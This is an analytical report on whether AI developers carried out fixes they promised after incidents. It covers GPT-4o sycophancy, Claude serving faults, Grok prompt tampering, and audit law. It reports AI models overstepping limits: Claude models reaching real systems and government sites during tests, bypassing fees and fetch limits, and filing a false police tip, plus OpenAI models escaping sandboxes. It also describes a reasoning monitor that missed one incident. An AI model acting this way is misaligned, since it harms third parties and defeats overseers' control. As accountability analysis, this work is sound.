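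OpenAI withdrew the GPT‑4o update within days and published two lists of further changes. In the April list, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it mostly promised changes to the model, including refined training and more "guardrails" for honesty. It also promised a choice of default personalities, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. The list of 2 May contains six improvements to testing, launch decisions and communication.

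The table includes all six, the withdrawal, and the choice of personalities. Picking that one promise from April favours OpenAI, because users could see whether the company had kept it, whereas nobody could say when it had built enough guardrails.

| Change | Announced | Deadline | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the earlier GPT-4o | April 2025 | Already done | ChatGPT was using the earlier version by 2 May | Reported done |
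| Let users choose from several default personalities | April 2025 | None | OpenAI's 2026 account of the goblins describes an optional "Nerdy" personality | Reported done |
| Treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch | 2 May 2025 | None | The GPT-5.1 system card gives results for behaviour but no limit that would stop a launch | Unresolved |
| Let volunteers try some models before launch | 2 May 2025 | None | Nothing conclusive | Unresolved |
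| Give more weight to hands-on checks by staff | 2 May 2025 | None | Nothing conclusive | Unresolved |
| Improve automated tests and user trials | 2 May 2025 | None | OpenAI has tested unreleased models on replayed conversations | Partly done |
| Test better whether models follow OpenAI's principles for behaviour | 2 May 2025 | None | Tests for mental health and emotional reliance became standard in October 2025 | Partly done |
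| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | 2 May 2025 | None | Nothing conclusive | Unresolved |

OpenAI withdrew the update in about 24 hours but took months to change its tests. In May 2025, it wrote that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its launch process. It added that research to the process five months later.

OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour problems is the most important one on the list and the hardest to check. The company committed to doing this "even when metrics like A/B testing look good" (an A/B test compares two versions on real users). In November 2025 it launched GPT-5.1 Instant, although that model did worse on emotional reliance than the October model in OpenAI's own tests. Staff may have discussed the result and judged it acceptable because it was still far better than the August model's. Without a published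 limit, outsiders can't tell whether staff made that decision or failed to apply the new rule.

The choice of personalities that OpenAI had promised after one behavioural fault helped to cause another, though a harmless one. The Nerdy personality was behind much of ChatGPT's talk of goblins. OpenAI later retired Nerdy, but the record still lists the promise as done because the company had not promised that particular personality.

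OpenAI's tests still missed some failures after the company improved them. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes new kinds of failure in a model that could work on a task for a long time. The tests run before the model's release to a limited number of staff had missed them. OpenAI paused access and then built new tests from what it had learned. This doesn't break a promise, because the company had warned in May 2025 that its tests wouldn't catch everything. But "improve our tests" can't be finished while the models keep gaining abilities that the tests were not written for.

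### Three faults in Claude's answers

Anthropic's incident in the summer of 2025 did not begin with a new model. Three faults in the systems that run its Claude models made their answers worse:

- From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.
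- From 25 August, a wrong setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- In late August, new code exposed a bug in the software for some of Anthropic's chips, which could make a model overlook the likeliest next word.

About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

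In a status page notice on 12 September 2025, *Model output quality*, Anthropic promised to publish a technical postmortem the following week. *A postmortem of three recent issues* appeared five days later.

| Change | Announced | Deadline | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a technical postmortem | 12 September 2025 | The following week | Published on 17 September | Shown by outside evidence |
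| Send requests to the right servers | 17 September 2025 | None | Complete on Anthropic's own platforms and Google's cloud, still under way on Amazon's | Partly done |
| Withdraw the wrong setting and test for stray characters | 17 September 2025 | Already done | Anthropic's postmortem | Reported done |
| Use an exact method to find the likeliest words | 17 September 2025 | Already done | Anthropic's postmortem | Reported done |
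| Develop tests that better separate working systems from broken ones | 17 September 2025 | Already done | Anthropic's postmortem, which also promises further improvement | Reported done |
| Run quality tests continuously on live systems | 17 September 2025 | None | Nothing conclusive | Unresolved |
| Build tools to trace users' complaints without weakening privacy | 17 September 2025 | None | Nothing conclusive | Unresolved |

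The status page marked the incident as resolved on the day the postmortem appeared, while the routing fix was still being rolled out to customers who use Claude through Amazon. The page may cover only Anthropic's own services, and the fault had affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service. But a customer using Amazon's service who read only the status page could have thought the fix was already in place.

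Anthropic needed more than one attempt to withdraw the code behind the chip problem. It withdrew the code from the model Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug and withdrew it there on 12 September. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code from that model too, as a precaution.

The same bug's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely next word. It added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had found and repaired the cause. The workaround had been hiding a second bug, in a shortcut for quickly finding the most likely words, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. This is the clearest reversal of a fix in the five episodes, but it isn't in the count because Anthropic had not promised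 the workaround in public. Anthropic could truthfully have marked both the workaround and the later repair as done in a tracker. The failure came from replacing the workaround with the repair without a test that would reveal what else the workaround did.

Complaints about quality returned in 2026, when developers accused Anthropic of quietly making changes that degraded Claude Code (Fortune, June 2026). Those complaints concern changes to the tool, so they don't show whether Anthropic runs the continuous tests it promised for the systems behind the model. Customers may not be able to tell a change to the tool from a fault in those systems.

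### Grok's instructions

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt in the early hours of 14 May. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, the company said that someone had bypassed its existing review process for such changes.

xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when it blamed a change by a former OpenAI employee, as The Decoder noted. If both explanations are right, this was a recurrence: two unauthorised changes to the same set of instructions in about three months. The May statement promised three changes, and xAI also restored the earlier prompt.

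| Change | Announced | Deadline | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the earlier prompt | 16 May 2025 | Already done | xAI's statement | Reported done |
| Publish Grok's prompts on GitHub | 16 May 2025 | Immediately | Journalists read and quoted them | Shown by outside evidence |
| Make sure that employees can't change a prompt without review | 16 May 2025 | None | Nothing conclusive | Unresolved |
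| Set up a team to monitor Grok's answers at all hours | 16 May 2025 | None | Nothing conclusive | Unresolved |

xAI quickly kept its promise to publish Grok's prompts. TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* describes the published text, which tells Grok to be extremely sceptical, and says that xAI and Anthropic were among the few major developers to make their prompts public.

Publishing the prompt helps only if the published text matches the one in use. An employee who can change the live prompt without review can probably also leave the public copy unchanged, so the second promise, to require review, is the more important protection against another unauthorised change. xAI could have shown that this requirement works by having someone try to bypass it and publishing the result.

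In July 2025, Grok published antisemitic posts on X. Public prompts had evidently not been enough to prevent another serious incident. However, the posts don't show whether xAI had kept its other two promises, to review prompt changes and to have a monitoring team. A reviewer can approve a harmful instruction, and a model can produce hateful text even under an acceptable one. A monitoring team can respond only after something has appeared, so if the team existed, it should be judged by how quickly it removed the posts and stopped new ones.

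### Claude on the live internet

The promises made in 2026 concern models that act on other people's computers. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were told to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional network and that they had no internet access, but an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations.

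Anthropic had just completed most of a large security programme. In April it had prioritised security over other work, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. But Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the programme overlooked evaluations, the tests of what a model can do, especially those run by other companies. Completing most of the programme therefore did not prevent a failure in that area.

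Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations in response. It then built a monitor that checks a model's actions as they happen. If the model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company resumed the tests once this and other measures were in place. The table also includes promises from September and October, but not the planned outside review.

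| Change | Announced | Deadline | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block escapes from test environments as they happen | 31 August 2026 | Already done | Anthropic found that the monitors reliably catch the behaviour behind the incidents | Reported done |
| Have outside testers adopt stricter practices | 31 August 2026 | Already done | Outside tests resumed under the new practices | Reported done |
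| Update a monitor for training tasks that are still on hold | 31 August 2026 | "Soon" | Nothing conclusive | Unresolved |
| Share safety practices for partners that use Claude Mythos 5 | 31 August 2026 | "Soon" | Nothing conclusive | Unresolved |
| Publish an analysis of the July incidents | 31 August 2026 | "In the coming weeks" | Published on 9 September | Shown by outside evidence |
| Publish an analysis of the UK institute's incident | 31 August 2026 | "In the coming weeks" | Published on 23 October | Shown by outside evidence |
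| Publish regular reports on model behaviour, with clear criteria | 9 September 2026 | None | Reports on 9 and 23 October | Partly done |
| Turn off live internet access in all internal evaluations | 9 October 2026 | Already done | Anthropic's report | Reported done |
| Move internal agents to centrally managed systems | 9 October 2026 | None | Under way in October | Partly done |

The September analysis corrected two parts of the July account. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident there, which dated from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts in two stages and found no other case as severe.

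The other correction changed what needed fixing. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. Closing the internet connection is enough to fix an operational failure, but a reckless model could still do harm wherever the connection has to stay open.

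The behaviour was only partly fixed. In one recreation of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude, as the model had, that the systems were simulated.

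### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less severe cases outside these hacking tests. Claude models ran commands on other organisations' servers, worked around a fee to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

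In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the police form there to claim that it had seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

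Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the dates, partly from reporting by TechCrunch:

| Event | Date | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| Claude submits the tip | 18 July | 0 |
| Anthropic discovers it | 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic tells the police | 7 October (8 October in Anthropic's account) | 81 or 82 |
| Anthropic publishes its report | 9 October | 83 |

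The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic didn't know about the tip for nearly nine-tenths of the time before the police heard of it. If the company had told them on the day it found the tip, they would still have waited more than ten weeks. A rule requiring faster notification of victims would therefore have helped much less than a monitor that detected the form.

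The tip also came before any of the promises in the table, so it doesn't show that the August fixes failed. It does suggest they were too narrow, because the August rules kept most hacking tests off the internet, while this model was browsing ordinary web pages in a task unrelated to hacking. The October suspension covers all internal evaluations.

Anthropic says it will keep live access off until it confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is better than a bare promise to improve monitoring because it ties the end of the suspension to a result, but "reliably" could mean many things. In Anthropic's tests, its new tools blocked all the cases in the report. That is encouraging, but a few known cases are a weak test of what a model might do next.

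The October report and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which came out two weeks later, partly fulfill the promise made in September to report regularly. Two reports in about six weeks are a good start, but too few to establish a routine.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused work on its most capable models twice in the second half of 2026. By July, it had disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw. After what it calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), it stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune (2026) called this the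 first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had added controls to isolate risky work from the internet, designed so that breaking into one part would not be enough to get out. Many research jobs were still on hold because they had not yet met the new standard.

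In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that work had resumed with tighter controls, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

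| Change | Announced | Deadline | Later evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate risky research from the internet | 18 August 2026 | None | A research model gained limited access in September | Partly done |
| Publish a technical report on the Hugging Face incident | 18 August 2026 | "In the coming weeks" | Nothing conclusive | Unresolved |
| Revise the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous abilities | 18 August 2026 | None | Nothing conclusive | Unresolved |
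| Write a framework for safety cases | 28 September 2026 | None | OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November | Partly done |
| Keep the training of its most advanced models off the internet | 23 October 2026 | Already done | OpenAI repeated this in November | Reported done |
| Be able to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds | 18 November 2026 | Already done | OpenAI's statement | Reported done |

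The September incident is the closest case in the record to a promised fix failing. A model got through OpenAI's new isolation about a month after the company described it. But OpenAI had written in August that it had only "started implementing" the stronger requirements, and the model may have been running on a system that did not have them yet. Cloudflare was in the same position in December 2025, when it had a second outage before the fixes from the first were in place. OpenAI also responded similarly, moving from improving the protection to removing the risky route altogether.

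A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. Aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines during the second pause and described full safety cases as a goal. By November OpenAI had introduced them and required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and again before its public release. The record lists this as partly done because a document called a safety case may still fall short of the standard OpenAI set itself.

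OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) groups its safeguards by stage: research, internal use, and public release. The most precise commitment is a time limit for stopping a model, which 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports as 35 seconds from the order. On 9 November, OpenAI's *Safety* page had announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

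The 35-second limit from November starts only when a person or program orders a shutdown, so it does not shorten the time staff take to decide. In August, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors surfacing a concern, and expected them to pause the activity if they could not rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes. A model could therefore run for an hour after the first sign of trouble. If staff still need the full hour, the total is now an hour and 35 seconds, instead of an hour plus however long the shutdown used to take. The larger improvement is that software now stops a training job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

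### Quick reversals and slow promises

Counted together, the 34 changes divide as follows:

| Kind of change | Outside evidence | Reported done | Partly done | Unresolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo a change or switch something off | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Repair or build software | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| Change testing, review or staffing | 0 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 13 |
| Publish something | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
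| All | 4 | 11 | 7 | 12 | 34 |

The companies have fully carried out at least 15 of the 34 promised changes (44%), mostly by their own account. The true figure could be as high as 100%, because the rest are listed as partly done or unresolved and the companies may since have finished them. No change is listed as "reversed" or "no public evidence".

Developers have completed all five reversals they promised, but only two of the 13 changes to testing, review and staffing. Reversals are easier because engineers already have the earlier version or can cut a connection, and they do the work while users are complaining. Staff have to remember and follow a new launch rule at the next launch, when the incident is months old and they want to release something.

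But part of the gap exists because companies usually announce a reversal after making it. Ten of the 11 changes with the status "reported done" were already in place when the company described them. Without those ten, the companies have fully carried out 5 of the remaining 24 changes (21%). Four of the five were promises to publish something, and the fifth was OpenAI's promise to offer a choice of personalities.

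Promises to publish are often found to have been kept for a similar reason, since outsiders can see the published document. They can't see a change in how a company's managers decide on a launch unless the company describes a decision. The eight changes to testing, review and staffing may therefore be unresolved more because of secrecy than neglect.

These percentages cover five well-known episodes at three companies and leave out developers that never publish a postmortem, so they are not a completion rate for the AI industry. They also depend on how the record divides the work, and would change if, for example, it counted OpenAI's new isolation, monitoring and security testing as separate changes. They are not a fair way to rank the three companies either, because Anthropic's long reports contain more finished work to count than xAI's short statement.

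Microsoft's repair tables for Azure Front Door would be a good template for settling the open cases. OpenAI, for example, could republish the six improvements it promised in May 2025 with a status and date for each, and name one launch it delayed because of a model's behaviour.

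## Who can check that a promised fix was made?

If OpenAI published the status of each of the six promises it made in May 2025, readers would still have to trust its account. A certification auditor, a government customer or a financial supervisor can demand evidence, because a company that refuses may lose a certificate or a contract, or face a penalty. But most of these checks cover security weaknesses, not every action item in a postmortem.

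### Certificates and contracts

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Companies pay an outside certification body to confirm that they meet it, and many business customers ask for the certificate before they buy. Clause 10.2 of the 2022 edition covers nonconformities, which are failures to meet a requirement. The company must decide whether to remove the cause, take any action needed, and review whether the action worked. It must also keep records of the problem, the action and the result. A ticket marked "Fixed" would not be enough, because it doesn't show that anyone checked the fix.

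The certification body normally returns every year. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for such bodies, requires auditors to review what the company did about problems from the previous audit, but they may look at only a sample of the problems the company found itself. Suppose a company has marked 40 fixes as complete and 10 of them don't work. An auditor who tests five at random has a 22% chance of finding nothing wrong. If the auditor tests ten, the chance falls to about 4%.

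A postmortem's action items may also fall outside the audit. The standard covers the availability of information as well as its secrecy, so it can apply to an outage. But the company chooses which parts of its business to certify. The ferry company could also treat its double charges as an ordinary software bug and never enter them in its corrective-action records. Customers usually see only the certificate.

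Under 44 U.S.C. § 3554(b)(6), each US federal agency must have a process for planning, carrying out, evaluating and documenting remedial action on security. Agencies record the work in a dated list called a "plan of action and milestones", which they must keep up to date under control CA-5 of NIST SP 800-53, the government's security catalogue. Under § 3555, an inspector general or outside auditor evaluates each agency's security programme every year.

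FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has traditionally asked providers for an updated plan for fixes every month. It gave them 30 days to fix high-risk vulnerabilities, 90 for moderate-risk ones and 180 for low-risk ones. It began overhauling its process in 2025.

The Pentagon has a stricter rule for its contractors, 32 CFR § 170.21. A contractor that narrowly misses full compliance can receive a conditional status while it finishes the remaining items, most of which must be minor. If the contract requires outside certification, an outside assessor must confirm within 180 days that the contractor has closed every item, or the status expires. Few postmortem action items have a consequence like that. But the rule covers unmet requirements from a fixed set of security requirements, so it would usually not apply to a fix that engineers thought of after an outage.

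### What a bank's supervisor can ask

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) comes closest to a legal check on postmortem action items. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It is unrelated to Google's DORA research programme.

Article 13(2), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 13.2*, requires a firm to review any major technology incident that disrupts its core activities. The review must analyse the causes and identify the improvements needed. If the supervisor asks, every firm except the very smallest must report "the changes that were implemented" as a result of the review.

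A firm that identified ten improvements and made three could answer that request truthfully by listing the three. The supervisor would have to compare the answer with the review, which it can do because Article 50 lets supervisors see relevant documents and inspect a firm on site.

The reports that firms must send without being asked are less useful for checking fixes. Under Article 19, in the text hosted by Springlex (2022), a firm must submit its final incident report once it has analysed the root cause, whether or not it has put any remedy in place. A supervisor who wants to know about the remedy has to follow up later. The public learns even less, because the EU's financial authorities publish only a yearly summary that covers remedial actions but names no firms, according to *Article 22, Supervisory Feedback, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*.

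The act also applies directly to some technology companies. In November 2025, the authorities named 19 suppliers as critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Under Article 35, an overseer can request information from these suppliers, make recommendations, and demand reports on the remedies they have carried out in response to those recommendations. A supplier that doesn't comply risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The overseer could therefore probably find out which Azure repairs Microsoft has finished, information that Azure's public status labels don't show.

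### What the law requires of AI developers

AI developers have no equivalent of Article 13(2). The rules that apply to them are mostly about reporting incidents.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Corrective action | Proof that the developer took it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Required | Not required routinely | Little or no practical effect until December 2027 |
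| EU AI Act, Article 55 (the most capable general-purpose models) | "Without undue delay" | The report must cover "possible corrective measures" | Only if the European Commission asks | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The report must state any response, made or planned | Not required routinely | In effect, for companies that signed it |
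| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not required | Not required | In force since 1 January 2026 |

Article 73 is the only one of the four that plainly orders a developer to fix something. Its sixth paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to investigate a serious incident and take corrective action. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They did not postpone Article 73, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it probably binds almost nobody until the rules that define those systems apply.

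Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers can show that they comply with it by following a code of practice, which gives more detailed reporting rules. Signatories must update their report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They must describe the root cause and what, if anything, they have done or intend to do in response. A developer could therefore meet the reporting requirement by reporting a planned fix that it never makes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the act still applies to it.

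Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could use these powers to check a promised fix, but it is not required to.

SB 53 requires much less after an incident. The developer must tell California's emergency office the date, why the incident qualifies, what happened in plain terms, and whether the model was in internal use. The law also defines incidents narrowly, as events such as death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, so ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's antisemitic posts would almost certainly not have qualified.

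Another part of SB 53 may do more to make developers keep their promises. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it prohibits materially false statements about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If a developer writes a fix into its framework, failing to make that fix breaks the law. A promise in a blog post doesn't have the same legal force unless it concerns catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

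### What METR could verify

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the risk that models would cause great harm by pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

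METR's review was "relatively lightweight", and its only source was Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. METR could judge whether the arguments held up and whether the public version gave a fair picture. It concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version. A reviewer who has only a document can't confirm that a monitor described in it is running, or that it catches what it should. The review also couldn't cover the fixes that Anthropic promised from 31 August onwards, because the risk report came first.

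Anthropic gave METR more access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), providing extensive non-public data as well as the private report. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

An earlier review is a small example of an outsider following up on a correction. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and recommended larger and more detailed surveys. Anthropic planned to revise the report. METR wrote a second review based on the expected changes and promised to publish another if the final version differed materially. The same procedure would suit corrections to a model, although these are much harder to check than corrections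 to a document.

Preparing for an outside review can also reveal what an earlier search missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR noticed the set that the July search had missed, which contained the fourth break-in.

METR's role has since grown. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the October review, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team the kind of access its own employees have. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said the purpose of such teams was to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). This is the only outside check on AI developers described here whose stated purpose clearly includes past promises.

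Gyges argues that METR can't check that promised fixes were made, because it has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can take away any powers it has. METR acknowledges the ties, though its blunt verdict in October suggests they haven't kept it from criticising Anthropic. The objection about power is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access after an unwelcome finding, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

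### The auditors due by 31 December

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they get into other systems.
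2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the others and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies gave themselves until the end of the year to create their internal teams and hire outside auditors to "monitor model safety", in the words of a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. But the pledges are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire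 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Neither the accord's four layers nor the December dates require auditors to check past promises. They would check a promised fix only if it is now one of the company's controls. Anthropic's monitor for escapes from test environments should qualify, but OpenAI's promise to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT probably would not. The accord also leaves it to the internal team and the board to make sure that problems get fixed, so an auditor who finds a broken control could have no duty to return and check whether it works.

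The accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what independence means, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also calls for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper rivals. Both authors work for firms that sell audits and might gain from rules that exclude competitors, but the accord does lack these definitions.

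A company could close much of this gap by giving its auditor a list of every fix it has publicly promised and asking the auditor to report the status of each. The list would be short even if it covered all three developers in the record of 34 changes.

### Should companies publish unfinished fixes?

Without such an audit, outsiders depend on what companies disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, 2025) used public evidence to score 16 companies on commitments they made in 2023. The average score was just over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some of them may have had good security that they didn't disclose, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean neglect.

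Secrecy is sometimes justified. An attacker can learn from an open item where a system is weak, and a list of what a monitor misses would help anyone trying to get past it. This is a strong reason to withhold the details of an unrepaired security hole, but a weak one for most other items. For example, knowing that the ferry company's stand-in processor answers too quickly would not help anyone do much harm. Microsoft already publishes unfinished Azure repairs, some with completion dates months away.

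Delayed publication would deal with most of the sensitive cases. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, generally gives the developer 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details even if the flaw is still there. If the developer fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days so users can install the update. A company could likewise publish the number of open action items and their due dates immediately, and describe each sensitive item after the fix or after a fixed period, whichever came first. Without the fixed period, a company could keep an item secret forever by never finishing it. Some AI fixes take longer than 90 days, so an outside auditor might need the power to grant extensions.

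A confidential audit suits items that would stay dangerous for longer, but the public then has to trust the auditor. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and explain which findings depended on the redacted evidence. Similarly, SB 53 lets developers redact required documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. An auditor of promised fixes could likewise publish how many it tested, how many worked and how many it was not allowed to describe.

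The other objection is that lawyers will make promises vaguer if a missed one can be used in court. Some evidence from data breaches supports this. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, insurers, investigators and others, reports that lawyers often tell breach investigators not to recommend improvements, for fear that the recommendations will help someone suing the company. Legal caution might also explain why AI developers gave a firm date for only two of the 34 changes they promised, although engineers may not have known how long the work would take.

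US law gives a company more protection for a completed fix than for an unfinished one. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, someone suing over an incident generally can't use repairs made afterwards to prove the company was negligent. The rule covers measures a company has taken, so if it only promised a repair and the same failure happens again, the promise may help show that it knew about the danger. A company can lower that risk by finishing the work or recording why it decided against it. It can also publish facts ("in use on all servers since 3 March") and label its dates as estimates, as Microsoft does for Azure.

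Confidentiality offers less legal protection than companies may expect. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs an investigator's report on its data breach, even though the bank's lawyers had directed the investigator's work. More reliable protection would require legislation. US law already bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from lawsuits for damages (49 U.S.C. § 1154(b)), which lets the board write frankly about causes. A similar rule for reports on promised fixes would make it safer for companies to describe their progress exactly, but it could deprive injured people of evidence. Legislators could limit that loss by protecting only the status report and leaving the tickets, test results and logs behind it available to the courts.
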